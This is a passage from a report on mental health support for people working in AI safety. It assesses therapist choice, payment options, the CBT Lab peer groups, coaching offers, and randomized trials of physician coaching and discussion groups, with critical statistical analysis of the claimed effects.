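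Familiarity also has a drawback, because a therapist who enjoys talking about AI timelines could make it easier for clients to intellectualize their problems. Boettcher warns that clever clients can spend an hour on the evolutionary logic of status anxiety to avoid feeling anxious, and she admits to intellectualizing herself because it is comfortable. She says that understanding a problem intellectually is "approximately none" of the work.

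### Choosing someone inside or outside the community

Research on what makes therapy work suggests that the fit between client and therapist matters more than shared knowledge. Boettcher puts the average effect of therapy compared with no treatment at *d* = 0.8. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variation in outcomes that this explains is

*d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4) = 0.64 ÷ 4.64 ≈ 14%

This may overstate therapy's benefit somewhat, as comparisons with untreated people tend to. When researchers compare established therapies with each other, the type of therapy predicts little about how well clients do. A therapist's degree and years of experience don't predict much either, according to *How to Find and Choose a Therapist*. The better predictors are whether the client finds the therapist empathetic and trustworthy, agrees with them about the goals and expects the treatment to help. Some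 of this link may exist because people who are getting better probably warm to their therapist. These findings are averages, so someone with OCD should still look for a therapist who treats it.

A 2018 meta-analysis of 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients linked giving people the kind of therapy or therapist they preferred to fewer dropouts and modestly better results. That is a reason to look for a therapist who understands AI risk if a worker badly wants one, but it isn't evidence that knowledge of AI improves treatment for people who have no preference.

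The argument for seeing a therapist from inside the community is that the client can skip the background explanations and won't have to defend their values. The main concern is privacy, because the field is small. In a hub like Berkeley, a therapist may treat two people who share an office, or a grantee and the person who decides on their grant. A licensed therapist must keep what each client says confidential, but will still know it when treating the other. Some therapists refuse to see a client's close friends for this reason. Overlaps can also arise later, when a client changes jobs or the therapist joins a project that the client's employer funds. One member of the EA community found it easier to be honest about their feelings with a therapist outside it.

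Therapists also discuss cases with each other, which is ordinary good practice. Boettcher belongs to several groups that do this, including one for therapists connected with EA. But AI safety is a small field, and a description like "a policy researcher who just left a lab" might be enough to identify someone. Clients can ask how the therapist disguises cases, and what would happen if a colleague or funder came to the same practice.

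For most people, the safer choice is a therapist from outside the AI safety community who is curious and willing to read a page of background. A client can learn a lot by asking on the consultation call, "I think there's a serious chance that AI causes a catastrophe. How would you work with that?" A therapist who responds with reassurance is probably a poor fit. For someone whom ordinary therapy has already failed on this point, a therapist from inside the community makes more sense, preferably one who lives in another city.

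Other professions have avoided the dilemma by training outsiders. JTSN's *Resources for Journalists Seeking Therapy* describes a program that teaches clinicians about the stress and trauma of reporting and pairs each new class with a limited number of American journalists for free, time-limited therapy. The clinicians then join a wider network that other journalists can use. CPA-NA's *Climate-Aware Therapist Directory* lists more than 300 therapists, who must be licensed and belong to one of two professional alliances. AI safety is much smaller than either field, but a one-day training for 20 licensed therapists in the places where its people live would be manageable. It would also give clients more choice of therapists they won't meet at conferences.

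### Ways to pay

Payment depends on the country and the employer, and the cheapest routes usually give the client the least choice.

| Route | What the client pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| US insurance, in-network therapist | Often $10–50 a session, plus any deductible | Many good therapists don't take part or are full |
| US insurance, out-of-network therapist | Often $150–250 a session up front; some may come back | Client carries the cost and the paperwork |
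| UK National Health Service (NHS) | Nothing | Long waits, limited sessions, usually no choice of therapist |
| Employee assistance program (EAP) | Nothing | Short-term counseling only |
| Therapy budget from the employer | Nothing up to the limit | Claims may reveal who is in therapy |
| General wellbeing allowance | Nothing up to the limit | Therapy competes with the gym |

*A step by step guide to finding a good therapist* explains that many American therapists don't work with insurers because they may get less than half their normal fee. A therapist who claims to accept thirty insurers will probably just provide a "superbill", an itemized receipt that the client submits to request partial reimbursement. The client can still owe half the price or all of it. Trainees and associates charge much less but are less likely to take insurance, because they don't yet have a full license.

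Insurers also usually want a diagnosis. Boettcher told Rodriguez and colleagues that a therapist has to assign one even when the client's difficulties fit no category well. This requirement suits people in AI safety poorly, because their most common complaint is chronic strain. Some will accept a diagnosis to get reimbursed, but for people who don't want one on their medical record, an employer's therapy budget is worth more than better insurance.

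In the UK, people looking for a therapist can start with their family doctor or NHS 111. Insurance through a job may shorten the wait, but some employers use an agency that chooses the therapist and may not pay enough to attract the best ones. Changing therapists can be difficult in the NHS, so people who can afford to pay directly have far more say over who they see.

An employee assistance program (EAP) is cheap for the employer and quick to set up, and it suits a bereavement or a bad month better than long-standing depression. There is little evidence from this community. One respondent to the 2021 survey had used an EAP for help with a personal problem during a stressful time at work. Some respondents who got care through their employers and found it unhelpful attributed this to a wrong diagnosis. Before buying or renewing an EAP, an employer should ask the provider what share of eligible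 staff at similar organizations used it last year, how long they waited, how many sessions they could have, and whether they could change counselors. Any recovery figures the provider offers need a comparison group.

Low use of an EAP is hard to interpret, since staff may be well, may not know the program exists, or may not trust it. In a team of nine, the employer shouldn't ask for usage figures, because a report that one person called may be enough to identify the caller.

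A therapy budget costs more, but the amounts are predictable. Twelve sessions at $200 come to $2,400, so if three people in a nonprofit of nine use the budget in a year, the bill is $7,200. A general allowance of $1,000 covers only five sessions, and none if the employee has already spent it on a gym membership. Employers who can afford only one extra benefit should probably choose the therapy budget, and let it cover copays as well as full fees. Few people will send a therapist's receipt to the founder who sets their salary, so an outside bookkeeper should handle the claims.

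It isn't clear how many AI safety employers already offer generous mental health benefits. Someone who called for them in August 2026 guessed that many organizations were good at providing them, but conceded that this might be wrong. Job advertisements don't settle the question, because they list the benefits staff may claim without showing whether anyone has managed to use them.

Fellowships are an obvious place to add support because fellows are often meeting these ideas in detail for the first time. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes building therapy or resilience sessions into fellowships, along with regular support inside organizations and free services for the whole field, and gives a rough guess of $300,000 for all of it. Individual therapy for everyone would cost much more. At $200 a session, $300,000 buys 1,500 sessions, which is less than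 one for each of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places that people who run talent programs expected in 2026 alone. It would cover 12 sessions each for 125 people, so a fund of that size would have to be reserved for people who ask for therapy and can't get it any other way.

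## Running peer-led therapy-skills groups

In guided self-help, people learn therapy methods from a workbook with regular support from another person, which costs less than individual therapy. The main example in and around AI safety is the CBT Lab, which Rethink Wellbeing has run online since 2023 for people from the EA community. More than 230 people have taken part, including staff of 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety. The program has a workbook, a fixed schedule and exercises to do between meetings, unlike groups that meet only to talk.

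### From application to reunion

Applicants for the winter 2026–27 round fill in a form that takes about 25 minutes. The program is for people committed to doing a lot of good, but it doesn't suit all of them. According to Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, the 2024 round excluded people in acute crisis and people who rated their own social skills very low. Applicants had to sign a statement that they weren't in crisis, which is a weak check because someone desperate for help has a reason to sign. An organization that copies the program should have a clinician phone anyone whose answers are worrying, and should give people it turns away the name of a service that can see them.

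Staff then sort participants into groups of four to six. In 2025, Rethink Wellbeing matched people by availability, life stage, values and preferences. In 2024, it tried to group people of similar age and career stage because it expected them to bond better.

Grants make the program free, but participants put down a deposit of $200, or under $50 if they live in a lower-income country or are short of money. They get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. The deposit gives people a reason to attend when they don't feel like it, and it makes the data more complete. It could also keep someone in a group that is making them feel worse, so a program that copies it should refund anyone who leaves for health reasons.

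Groups meet by video for 90 minutes a week in weeks 1 to 8. Before each session, participants read a chapter of the workbook and try its exercises. In the session, they practice together and discuss how it went. The methods come from third-wave CBT, which adds acceptance and mindfulness to the older techniques, and participants can apply them to perfectionism, procrastination, anxiety or low mood. The program takes 4 to 5 hours a week, so reading and home practice take about 3. In weeks 9 to 11 participants practice on their own, and in week 12 the group meets once more.

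The facilitators are volunteers. In its 2025 call for them, Rethink Wellbeing required some experience of leading groups but no background in CBT or therapy. Facilitators keep the session to its structure, do the same reading and exercises as everyone else, and support the group between meetings, but they don't teach. In 2024, Rethink Wellbeing selected them through an interview and a short role-play. According to Rethink Wellbeing, a clinical psychologist now trains and oversees them all, and participants have rated them 9.3 out of 10 on average in nearly 1,000 weekly evaluations. People who had already dropped out would be missing from those ratings.

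Running a group takes volunteers roughly 42 to 58 hours, with up to 10 hours of preparation and then 4 to 6 hours a week for eight weeks. In a group of five, that is 8 to 12 hours per participant, about as long as a therapist would spend on a short course of individual therapy. The format saves clinicians' time but needs a steady supply of volunteers, and the Mental Health Navigator ran out of them.

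### What changed for participants

The fullest evaluation is a preprint, *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, June 2026). It followed 218 people who took the standard program between 2023 and 2025. At least three of its seven authors have worked or volunteered for Rethink Wellbeing.

The researchers combined several questionnaires into three overall scores and compared participants' scores before the program and at week 12. Positive mental health improved by *d* = 0.59 to 0.70, depending on the year. Mental health burden, which covers symptoms, fell by 0.46 to 0.53, and self-reported productivity rose by 0.37 to 0.52. Most of these effects are moderate by the usual standard. But combined scores tend to give larger effect sizes than single questionnaires, because averaging reduces noise and effect sizes are calculated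 by dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks as noise falls.

The results for depression and anxiety are easier to interpret because they are in ordinary points:

| Year | PHQ-8 (depression), start to week 12 | Change in GAD-7 (anxiety) | Sessions attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.72 to 6.78 (−1.94) | −1.81, not significant | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.90 to 7.31 (−2.59) | −1.17, not significant | 81% |
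| 2025 | 8.58 to 6.22 (−2.36) | −2.05, significant | 90% |

PHQ-8 scores fell significantly in all three rounds, but anxiety fell significantly only in 2025, probably because that round was larger, which makes it easier to distinguish a two-point change from chance. The first round had 42 participants and the 2024 round had 57, which leaves about 119 for 2025. The trend is consistent across the three years, and attendance of 80 to 90% is good for a free online program.

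In 2024, participants could also choose one of two other formats. CBT Mini (43 people) used the same methods with less guidance. It was registered as having three meetings instead of nine, in groups of up to 30. IFS Peer (37 people) kept the small groups but taught Internal Family Systems (IFS), a therapy that treats inner conflicts as a dialogue between parts of the mind. Participants read a few chapters of a self-therapy book each week.

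Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three formats at week 12 in depression, anxiety or any of the overall scores. The standard program showed the most consistent improvement, while changes in the other two were less consistent or less certain. Attendance differed more, averaging 81% in the standard program, 74% in IFS Peer and 51% in CBT Mini, or about one and a half of CBT Mini's three meetings.

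These results do not show that the formats work equally well. The degrees of freedom in the statistical test imply that only about 95 of the 137 participants were in the week-12 comparison of PHQ-8 scores, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also chose their own format, and those who wanted only three meetings may have been busier or less troubled than those who wanted nine. An organizer who is short of volunteers could reasonably try the lighter format, but should expect many people to skip the meetings. The results give no reason to choose IFS over CBT unless participants prefer it.

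In its announcement, Rethink Wellbeing advertises this research as a "pre-registered, controlled clinical trial", but later acknowledges that participants chose their format, that there was no untreated group, and that the results therefore don't show what the program caused. The "control groups" in the registration received other versions of the program, though most readers will take "controlled" to mean that some people received none. The comparison of formats was registered in advance, but the three-year evaluation wasn't.

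Rethink Wellbeing could have run a better study. At the end of 2023, it announced a randomized trial with about 150 people for the following year, but it then ran a study of roughly that size in which people chose for themselves instead of being assigned at random. More than 350 people had applied for the 42 places in the first round, so drawing lots among suitable applicants would have provided a comparison group with little extra effort.

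### How much would have improved anyway

Many people sign up for a program like this during a bad spell. If someone's score is unusually high the first time, it will probably be closer to their normal level the next time, even if nobody helps them. This is called regression to the mean. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected second score is

average + *r* × (first score − average)

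Here "average" is the average score in the population the person comes from, and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose the community's average PHQ-8 score is 6 and scores taken 12 weeks apart correlate at 0.6. People who score 10 at the start can then expect to score 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.4 at the end, a fall of 1.6 points without any treatment.

Some people also truly recover in that time, because episodes of depression end and deadlines pass. According to *Not just spontaneous remission*, many patients improve between their first assessment and the start of treatment. Participants in the CBT Lab apply weeks before the program starts, so some of the rebound may already have happened by the time they fill in the first questionnaire, in which case it would inflate their measured improvement slightly less.

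Waitlist groups show how large these changes can be. A meta-analysis by Posternak and Miller found that depressive symptoms fell by 10 to 15% over 2 to 20 weeks without treatment, as reported in *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, a paper on research into brain injury. We can subtract that from the CBT Lab's best year for depression, 2024:

- Total fall: 9.90 − 7.31 = 2.59 points, or 26%
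- Expected fall without treatment: 10 to 15% of 9.90, or about 1.0 to 1.5 points
- Remainder: 1.1 to 1.6 points

On this estimate, the program might account for about 40 to 60% of the improvement. With a standard deviation of 5, as in the earlier examples, that share is a small effect size of 0.2 to 0.3. Another meta-analysis, cited in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, found that depression scores in control groups fell by 18%. A fall of that size would leave only 0.8 points of improvement that might be due to the program.

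*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials that randomly assigned patients to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment. For depression, spontaneous recovery accounted for 35% of the improvement and placebo effects for another 24%. If the same shares applied to the CBT Lab, 41% of the 2.59 points would be left, or 1.1 points, which is similar to the previous result.

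These estimates are rough because the people in depression trials are usually more depressed than the CBT Lab's participants, and their scores may fall by a different percentage. The subtraction may also overstate the program's effect. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* that there is considerable evidence that comparing therapy with a waitlist exaggerates its effect.

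The same problem affects a claim about life satisfaction. Rethink Wellbeing told donors that participants gained about 1 point on a 10-point scale, more than people gain from finding a partner (0.59) or a job (0.70). Those two figures come from comparing different people at one point in time, while the CBT Lab's figure is a rise among people who had just signed up for help. Some of that rise would have happened anyway.

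### Eight extra hours and a twentyfold return

For the 2024 round, Rethink Wellbeing reported productivity gains equivalent to 8 extra working hours a week. It had reported about 9 hours for 2023, and its 2026 announcement repeated the figure of 8. A footnote to the 2024 results shows where the hours come from:

2.7 more hours worked + 5.2 hours from higher productivity = 7.9 hours

Only 2.7 of the hours come from participants' reports of time spent working. The other 5.2 come from their ratings of their own productivity, which implied that they were about 19% more productive while working. (If 19% equals 5.2 hours, the average participant was working about 27 hours a week, which is plausible for a program with many students.) Converting the ratings into hours assumes that someone who feels 19% more productive gets 19% more done. But people who are less depressed also tend to judge their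 own work more kindly, so the ratings may partly count the improvement in mood a second time, and nobody checked them against finished work. Both figures are also before-and-after changes. Someone who applies after a terrible month at work will probably have a better one later, so regression to the mean affects these figures too.

Rethink Wellbeing then used the 8 hours to calculate a return of about 20 times the program's cost:

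8 hours × 48 weeks = 384 hours  
384 hours × $23.11 to $31.48 an hour = about $8,900 to $12,100

The two wages are the median and mean for US workers. The full price was about $550 per participant, so the return is 16 to 22 times the cost. The calculation assumes that the program caused the entire gain and that the gain lasted a year, although the reported change covers 12 weeks. It also leaves out participants' time. At 4 to 5 hours a week for 12 weeks, each participant spends 48 to 60 hours, worth at least $1,100 at the lower wage.

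The return is much smaller if we count only reported work hours up to week 12. Even if participants had worked the extra 2.7 hours in each of those weeks, the total would be 32 hours, worth about $750. That is 1.4 times the price and less than the value of the time participants spent on the program. At that rate, they would need 18 to 22 weeks to make up that time. The gain may well last that long, but this calculation isn't strong enough for a funder to count on a twentyfold return.

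Rethink Wellbeing also suggested that if one participant in ten donated their extra earnings to a top charity, this would save two or three lives for $5,500 in program fees. But researchers on fixed salaries don't earn more when they get more done.

Longer hours are also a doubtful measure of success. For a depressed student who had been managing 15 hours a week, working more can be a sign of recovery. But a good program might well reduce the hours of someone with burnout who works 60 hours a week and can't stop thinking about the job in the evening. The average combines both kinds of people, so a program that helped the second person work less would look worse by this measure.

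Members of the EA community raised a related concern from the beginning. One commenter on Rethink Wellbeing's *Boost your Mental Resilience to Grow your Impact* worried that the emphasis on productivity would reinforce the belief that people's well-being matters only because it makes them useful. The program manager replied that some people feel they don't deserve care for their own sake and join only if it might also help others. She said the sessions don't push productivity, and that participants can work on the belief that their worth depends on being productive. That is a fair reason to mention productivity in an advertisement, but a weaker one for making hours worked a headline result, since participants also read the posts that report results. Employers who pay for places should instead ask whether participants sleep better and can take a weekend off.

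### What randomized trials show

Trials of similar programs suggest that trained volunteers can teach CBT skills to people with depression. In Scotland, volunteers and staff from a charity led eight weekly 90-minute CBT classes for groups of up to 16. Researchers randomly assigned 142 people with low mood to start at once or wait six months. At six months, those offered the classes scored 3.6 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale than those still waiting (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.1), and 2.8 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale. The researchers lost touch with more than a quarter of participants, and the course's designer, who helped run the trial, earns royalties from the course.

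The classes helped the more depressed participants, with a difference of 5.4 points among those who started with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. The trial found no benefit among those who started at 9 or below, though this group had only 18 people. Participants in the CBT Lab start with an average PHQ-8 score of about 9, so many of them must be in the range where the Scottish classes had no clear effect. People with mild symptoms also have less room to improve. The trial set no upper limit on depression scores, so a high score alone is a poor reason to keep someone out of a group, as long as they aren't in crisis and can also see a clinician.

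A Korean trial comes closer to the CBT Lab's format. In *Efficacy of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Online Self-Help Group for Depression*, Yim, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with depressive symptoms to a video group or to a CBT app that they used alone. The groups had four to six members and met for seven sessions of about 50 minutes. Facilitators had only 30 to 40 minutes of training in the program and mostly kept time, but all were psychology graduate students or licensed psychologists.

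Depression scores in the groups fell from 27.0 to 15.2 on a scale that runs to 63, a before-and-after effect of *d* = 1.38. Among people on a separate waitlist, whom the researchers recruited later and without randomization, scores fell from 26.1 to 22.1. Compared with the waitlist, the effect of the groups was 0.68, about half as large. After three months, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

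The app did about as well as the groups. Its users' scores fell from 26.8 to 16.6, and the two randomized arms did not differ significantly right after the program or three months later. Suicidal thoughts fell significantly only among people in the groups, but the two arms did not differ significantly on that measure at the end of the program.

So the case for a group depends largely on whether people would keep using a workbook or an app on their own. In the Korean trial most did, but the researchers paid participants and sent app users weekly reminders. Etzelmueller et al. (2024) evaluated online self-help and found that fewer than half of the participants completed all the modules. Participants without guidance still improved by *d* = 0.83 from before to after. That is larger than any of the CBT Lab's before-and-after effects, so we can learn little from such figures about the value of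 a facilitator.

Rethink Wellbeing tells applicants that in randomized trials, CBT courses led by laypeople help about as much as individual therapy. Neither of these trials compared a group to seeing a therapist. They support the more modest claim that structured groups can reduce depression in people with a fair amount of it. An organizer could first offer someone with mild symptoms and a heavy workload a workbook or app, then a group if they give up on it. If the person is isolated, the organizer could offer a group straight away.

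### How groups fail

It is safer to start a group with six people, because dropouts can quickly leave a smaller group with too few members. Three of the CBT Lab's 42 participants dropped out in 2023, and 8 of 59 did in 2024. These rates are low, but at the 2024 rate about half of all groups of five would lose at least one member, and a group of four that loses two has only two left. In the Scottish trial, 25 of the 71 people offered classes straight away dropped out. Five had found other treatment, four had no time, and three said their mood was getting worse. The facilitator or a staff member should therefore contact anyone who misses a session without explanation, rather than assume that they are busy.

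Dropouts also distort the results. In 2024, Rethink Wellbeing had week-12 surveys from only 48 of the 59 people who started the standard program. If those 48 improved by 2.59 points on the PHQ-8 and the other 11 didn't change, the average improvement across all 59 would be 2.1 points. A program should report how many people started and send a short survey to those who left.

Home practice tends to fade. In the 2024 weekly evaluations, participants rated every part of the program except home practice above 7 out of 10 in weeks 2 to 6. Home practice was also the only part whose ratings were falling. Rethink Wellbeing suggested that the initial excitement had worn off and planned to improve the workbook. The workload may also contribute. Three hours of reading and exercises each week is a lot for someone who joined because they were exhausted, and a perfectionist can easily see unfinished homework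 as another failure. Organizers could mark one ten-minute exercise a week as essential and the rest as optional, and employers could let people do the program during working hours.

Someone who was fine when they applied may also become seriously unwell during the program. A lay facilitator shouldn't have to judge the danger alone. Yim and colleagues told facilitators to notify the research team immediately if a participant reported active suicidal thoughts, and gave them a few screening questions to ask. Any program needs a clinician whom facilitators can reach during sessions, and an emergency contact and location for each participant. It is also worth asking people who leave a session early to message the facilitators to say they are safe, as Borderline Support's *Peer Support Principles* does.

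The risk most specific to AI safety is that participants confide in someone who later interviews them for a job or decides on their grant. Fellow participants may promise confidentiality but, unlike therapists, have no legal duty to maintain it. Even someone who keeps that promise can't forget that an applicant once described being unable to work for three months. Matching participants by age and career stage increases the risk because it brings together people who will apply for the same positions. But participants who hold back because of this risk may get little from the group.

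Organizers can reduce the risk before the first meeting by asking applicants to name the people and organizations they want to avoid, placing colleagues in separate groups, and keeping grantmakers out of groups with people who might apply to them for funding. Mixing people from AI safety with people from other causes also helps. The group's confidentiality rules should cover who attended as well as what they said, and should allow people to describe a problem without naming their employer. If an employer pays for places, its invoice should list the number of places but no names.

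## Offering coaching and peer support

A coach can help someone who can't stop working at night decide what to change and stick to it, and meeting regularly with a few peers can make them feel less alone with the strain. They may not need therapy, or even a course in therapy skills such as the CBT Lab. Coaches and peers don't need a clinical license, so their help is usually quicker to arrange than therapy. But no regulator checks the quality of that help, so the organizer has to check it.

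### What a coach does

Coaching often consists of about six sessions over three to five months. In the first, which lasts an hour or more, the client describes what they want to change, and the coach helps them turn it into goals and a first step. Later sessions take 30 to 60 minutes. The client explains what they have done since the last session and what got in the way, and the two agree on what to try next. For example, a researcher who answers messages until midnight might agree to tell her team that she stops at seven, try it for two weeks, and then work out with the coach why it failed one evening.

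Coaches mostly ask questions, whereas mentors give advice from their own experience. Coaches don't diagnose or treat illness as therapists do, but both talk to clients about guilt and perfectionism, so a coach has to watch how unwell a client is. Planning the week may help someone who procrastinates, but it won't do much if the cause is depression.

A coach should refer a client to a clinician if the client mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm, relies on alcohol or drugs to get through the week, has repeated panic attacks, barely eats, or has felt low on most days for two weeks. Someone who hardly sleeps for days but feels full of energy and grand plans may be manic and needs urgent assessment. A lack of improvement after three or four sessions is also a reason to suggest a different kind of help. The coach should explain this at the first session, so that a later referral doesn't feel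 like a rejection. Coaching can sometimes continue alongside treatment, but it shouldn't replace treatment while the client puts off finding a therapist.

### Coaching offers in and around AI safety

Early coaching focused mainly on productivity. Lynette Bye founded EA Coaching in October 2017 and had held more than 800 sessions with over 100 clients by May 2019, according to her *Impact Report for Effective Altruism Coaching*. *Effective altruism coaching* lists $70,000 in grants to the service from effective altruism funds in 2019 and 2020. Other coaches work alone and set their own prices. One charged $375 for five introductory sessions and was willing to accept less, according to *Wellness coaching for early career EAs*.

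In *Apply for Productivity Coaching and AI Alignment Mentorship*, an alignment researcher who had originally trained as a therapist offered free productivity coaching to aspiring researchers. The researcher sensibly told people with a diagnosed or suspected mental health condition to ask their insurer about treatment instead. Combining coaching with research mentorship is more awkward, because a mentor may later write the client's reference, and clients who know this may keep quiet about how badly they are coping.

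Shay, a health coach, had been giving free sessions to people working on AI safety when a donation allowed her to take many more clients in partnership with AI Safety Support. She helped with sleep, stress, focus, exercise and ergonomics, and said that she was not a doctor and did not diagnose or treat. Her evidence was three testimonials, including one from a client who had spent about two years with fatigue and joint problems and had made almost no progress with doctors. Coaching may well have helped, but a coach with such a client should make sure a doctor stays involved. The arrangement relied on one coach and one donation, so an employer should check that the sessions are still available before listing them in a staff handbook.

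The most ambitious offer was Tee Barnett Coaching Training (TBCT), a six-month program for new coaches. *Coaching Training Program Launch* invited applications for the pilot in March 2023. Nine coaches took part, and Barnett set up a free matchmaking service to find them clients. Applicants could have introductory calls with up to three coaches, then work with one for three months at $50 to $100 an hour. Most would start with three to five sessions. More than 60 people had applied when Barnett described the service, about seven per coach. Some independent coaches report only a handful of inquiries, so this response suggests that people are more willing to try coaching when someone else narrows the choice and keeps the price down.

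Barnett also supervised the coaches more closely than someone running a directory can. They collected feedback after sessions, recorded some sessions with clients' permission, and discussed difficult cases with him. He planned to look into any coach whose clients left unusually early. But retention is an ambiguous measure, since clients may leave because they feel better or stay because they enjoy the coach's company. Barnett listed several ways the service could fail, including too little demand, too little benefit to clients, and people deciding on a coach from the online profile before any call. TBCT completed its first cycle, and Barnett published a long report on it. In the longer term, he hoped to have a group of trained coaches he could send to people in AI safety after an alarming event, when many of them would need support at once.

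In *Transformational Coaching for AI Alignment Researchers*, Jared Lucas asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to subsidize three months of coaching for 15 to 20 researchers whose institutions offered no support. He raised nothing. Donors left no comments explaining why, but an obvious weakness was that Lucas had coached 20 people in three years and planned to judge the results by feedback, testimonials and clients' reflections. A stronger proposal would have included a burnout questionnaire before and after the coaching and, if more than 20 people applied, a lottery for places.

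### Trials of coaching for physicians

Nobody has published a randomized trial of coaching for AI safety workers, so the best evidence comes from medicine. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested individual coaching by telephone. *Effect of a Novel Online Group-Coaching Program to Reduce Burnout* (Fainstad, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of group coaching for residents (doctors in specialist training). *Online Well-Being Group Coaching Program for Women Physician Trainees* (Mann, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a four-month version at 26 institutions. *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers for Burnout and Well-Being* (Kiser, Sterns and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which physicians coached each other. In all four trials, the comparison group waited for coaching.

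| Trial | Participants | Coaching | Effect on emotional exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 88 physicians | Six calls over 5 months, 3.5 hours in total | 6.7 points lower on a 54-point scale |
| Fainstad and colleagues | 101 women residents | Online groups for 6 months | 4.3 points lower on the same scale |
| Mann and colleagues | 1,017 women in training | Online groups for 4 months | 4.1 points lower on the same scale |
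| Kiser and colleagues | 138 physicians | Six sessions over 3 months, 6.5 hours in total | No significant difference |

The Mayo result looks the best, but chance gave it some help. Physicians assigned to coaching started out more exhausted, with an average score of 32.8 against 29.0 in the comparison group. Regression to the mean would have closed part of that gap without any coaching. If scores five months apart correlate at 0.6, the same assumption as in the CBT Lab example, we can correct for it:

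- Gap at the start: 32.8 − 29.0 = 3.8 points
- Part that would close anyway: 3.8 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 1.5 points
- Effect of coaching: 6.7 − 1.5 = 5.2 points, or *d* ≈ 0.46

That is still close to a moderate effect. The results for overall burnout need more caution. The rate fell from 73% to about 56% among coached physicians and rose from 60% to about 64% in the other group. The researchers reported a 22-point difference between these changes, but the groups ended only 9 points apart. The confidence interval for the 22-point difference, 19 to 25 points, is also far too narrow for a trial with 88 people. Coaching had no clear effect on depersonalization, job satisfaction or engagement, and the researchers warned that it can't replace improvements to the job.

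Group coaching uses less of the coach's time. Fainstad and colleagues offered two evening video calls a week, in which a coach worked with a few residents while the rest watched. Residents could also submit questions anonymously and do weekly worksheets. Twenty-three of the 50 residents offered coaching never asked for it on a call. The two coaches spent 65 hours on live and written coaching over six months, or 1.3 hours per resident. The coached residents were less exhausted and scored 1.3 points lower on an eight-point scale of impostor syndrome than those still waiting for coaching. But only 68% of the coached residents answered the final survey, compared with 88% of those waiting, and the coaches had designed the program and co-written the study.

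The larger trial has the same problem. Mann and colleagues received survey responses from 51% of the comparison group but only about 30% of those offered coaching. If people who disliked the program ignored the survey, the results are biased, and having a thousand participants doesn't correct that. A 2025 trial, *Medical students*, found that online group coaching had no effect on burnout or impostor syndrome among 390 students, although their self-compassion improved.

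Kiser and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern to the Mayo trial's, with less detachment from other people but no clear change in exhaustion. Fifteen of the 67 physicians assigned to coaching never started it, and the analysis left them out, so the groups compared were no longer strictly random.

Reviews don't resolve these differences. *Impact of coaching on physician wellness* covers 14 studies and reports that every quantitative one found a benefit on at least one outcome, but that standard is easy to meet when a study measures ten outcomes. *Individual-Focused Interventions for Physician Burnout* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies of coaching, mindfulness and peer groups and calculated a fall of 5.6 points in emotional exhaustion. However, it lists differences of only 0.5 to 1.3 points for four of the five randomized trials, and the sixth study had no control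 group, so I would not rely on the pooled figure.

### What carries over to AI safety

The coaching itself would need little adaptation. Physicians talked to their coaches about overscheduling, saying no, difficult colleagues and career direction, all of which come up in AI safety too. Residents resemble AI safety fellows, since both are early in their careers, in temporary posts and under constant assessment. Many AI safety workers also have more control over their day than a physician with a full clinic, so they may find it easier to act on what they decide in coaching. A coach can do less for someone whose employer has promised a funder too much work in too little time.

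The physician trials measured people when coaching ended or soon after, so the benefit might be gone within months. The volunteers in the Mayo trial were unusually burned out, and people who are only a bit tired may gain less. The Mayo coaches were credentialed and had experience working with physicians, and their coaching cost about $1,400 for 3.5 hours, or $400 an hour. The same hours with a TBCT coach would have cost $175 to $350, but nobody has tested whether newly trained coaches do as well.

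An employer could reasonably offer six sessions to anyone who is exhausted and wants them, rather than to the whole staff. Training a few people to coach their peers makes sense only for a larger pool of participants, so a nonprofit with nine staff would do better to pay an outside coach. Kiser and colleagues paid their physician coaches $200 an hour plus $2,500 each for training time. The program cost about $1,560 per participant in the first round and $970 without the training.

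A coach should have no power over the client's career. In the Colorado trial, coaches who supervised a resident in the clinic took no part in assessing that resident. This separation is harder to arrange in AI safety. One coach in the TBCT cohort worked in people operations at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, so its grantees would have had good reason to choose another coach.

### Discussion groups in paid time

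The strongest test of peer support also comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Intervention to Promote Physician Well-being, Job Satisfaction, and Professionalism*, West, Dyrbye and colleagues (2014) gave 74 physicians a paid hour away from patients every other week for nine months. Half, chosen at random, spent it in discussion groups of eight to ten, while the rest could use it however they liked. This is a much tougher comparison than a waitlist because it separates the value of the group from that of the free time.

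The groups met 19 times, and physicians attended 12 sessions on average. They talked about mistakes, meaning in their work and the balance between work and home. The facilitators were physicians with experience leading small groups. They had four hours of extra training and met every two weeks to discuss how their groups were going.

When the groups ended, West and colleagues found no significant difference on any outcome. Three months later, the share of physicians with high depersonalization had fallen by 15.5 percentage points in the groups and risen by 0.8 points among those with a free hour. A smaller difference remained after a year, as did a gain in engagement at work. Stress, depression and job satisfaction never differed clearly between the two sets of physicians. Emotional exhaustion fell about as much in both. After a year, the share with high scores was down 19 points in the groups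 and 16 points among those with a free hour.

Siedsma and Emlet (2015), in *Physician burnout*, conclude that the free hour probably helped by itself, because both arms improved more than colleagues outside the trial. That comparison wasn't randomized, and the volunteers had more conflict between work and home at the start, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean. Still, an employer who wants less exhausted staff could try the free hour first. The clearest benefit of the groups was less detachment from patients, which is also the benefit that transfers least easily to people who work on code or policy drafts.

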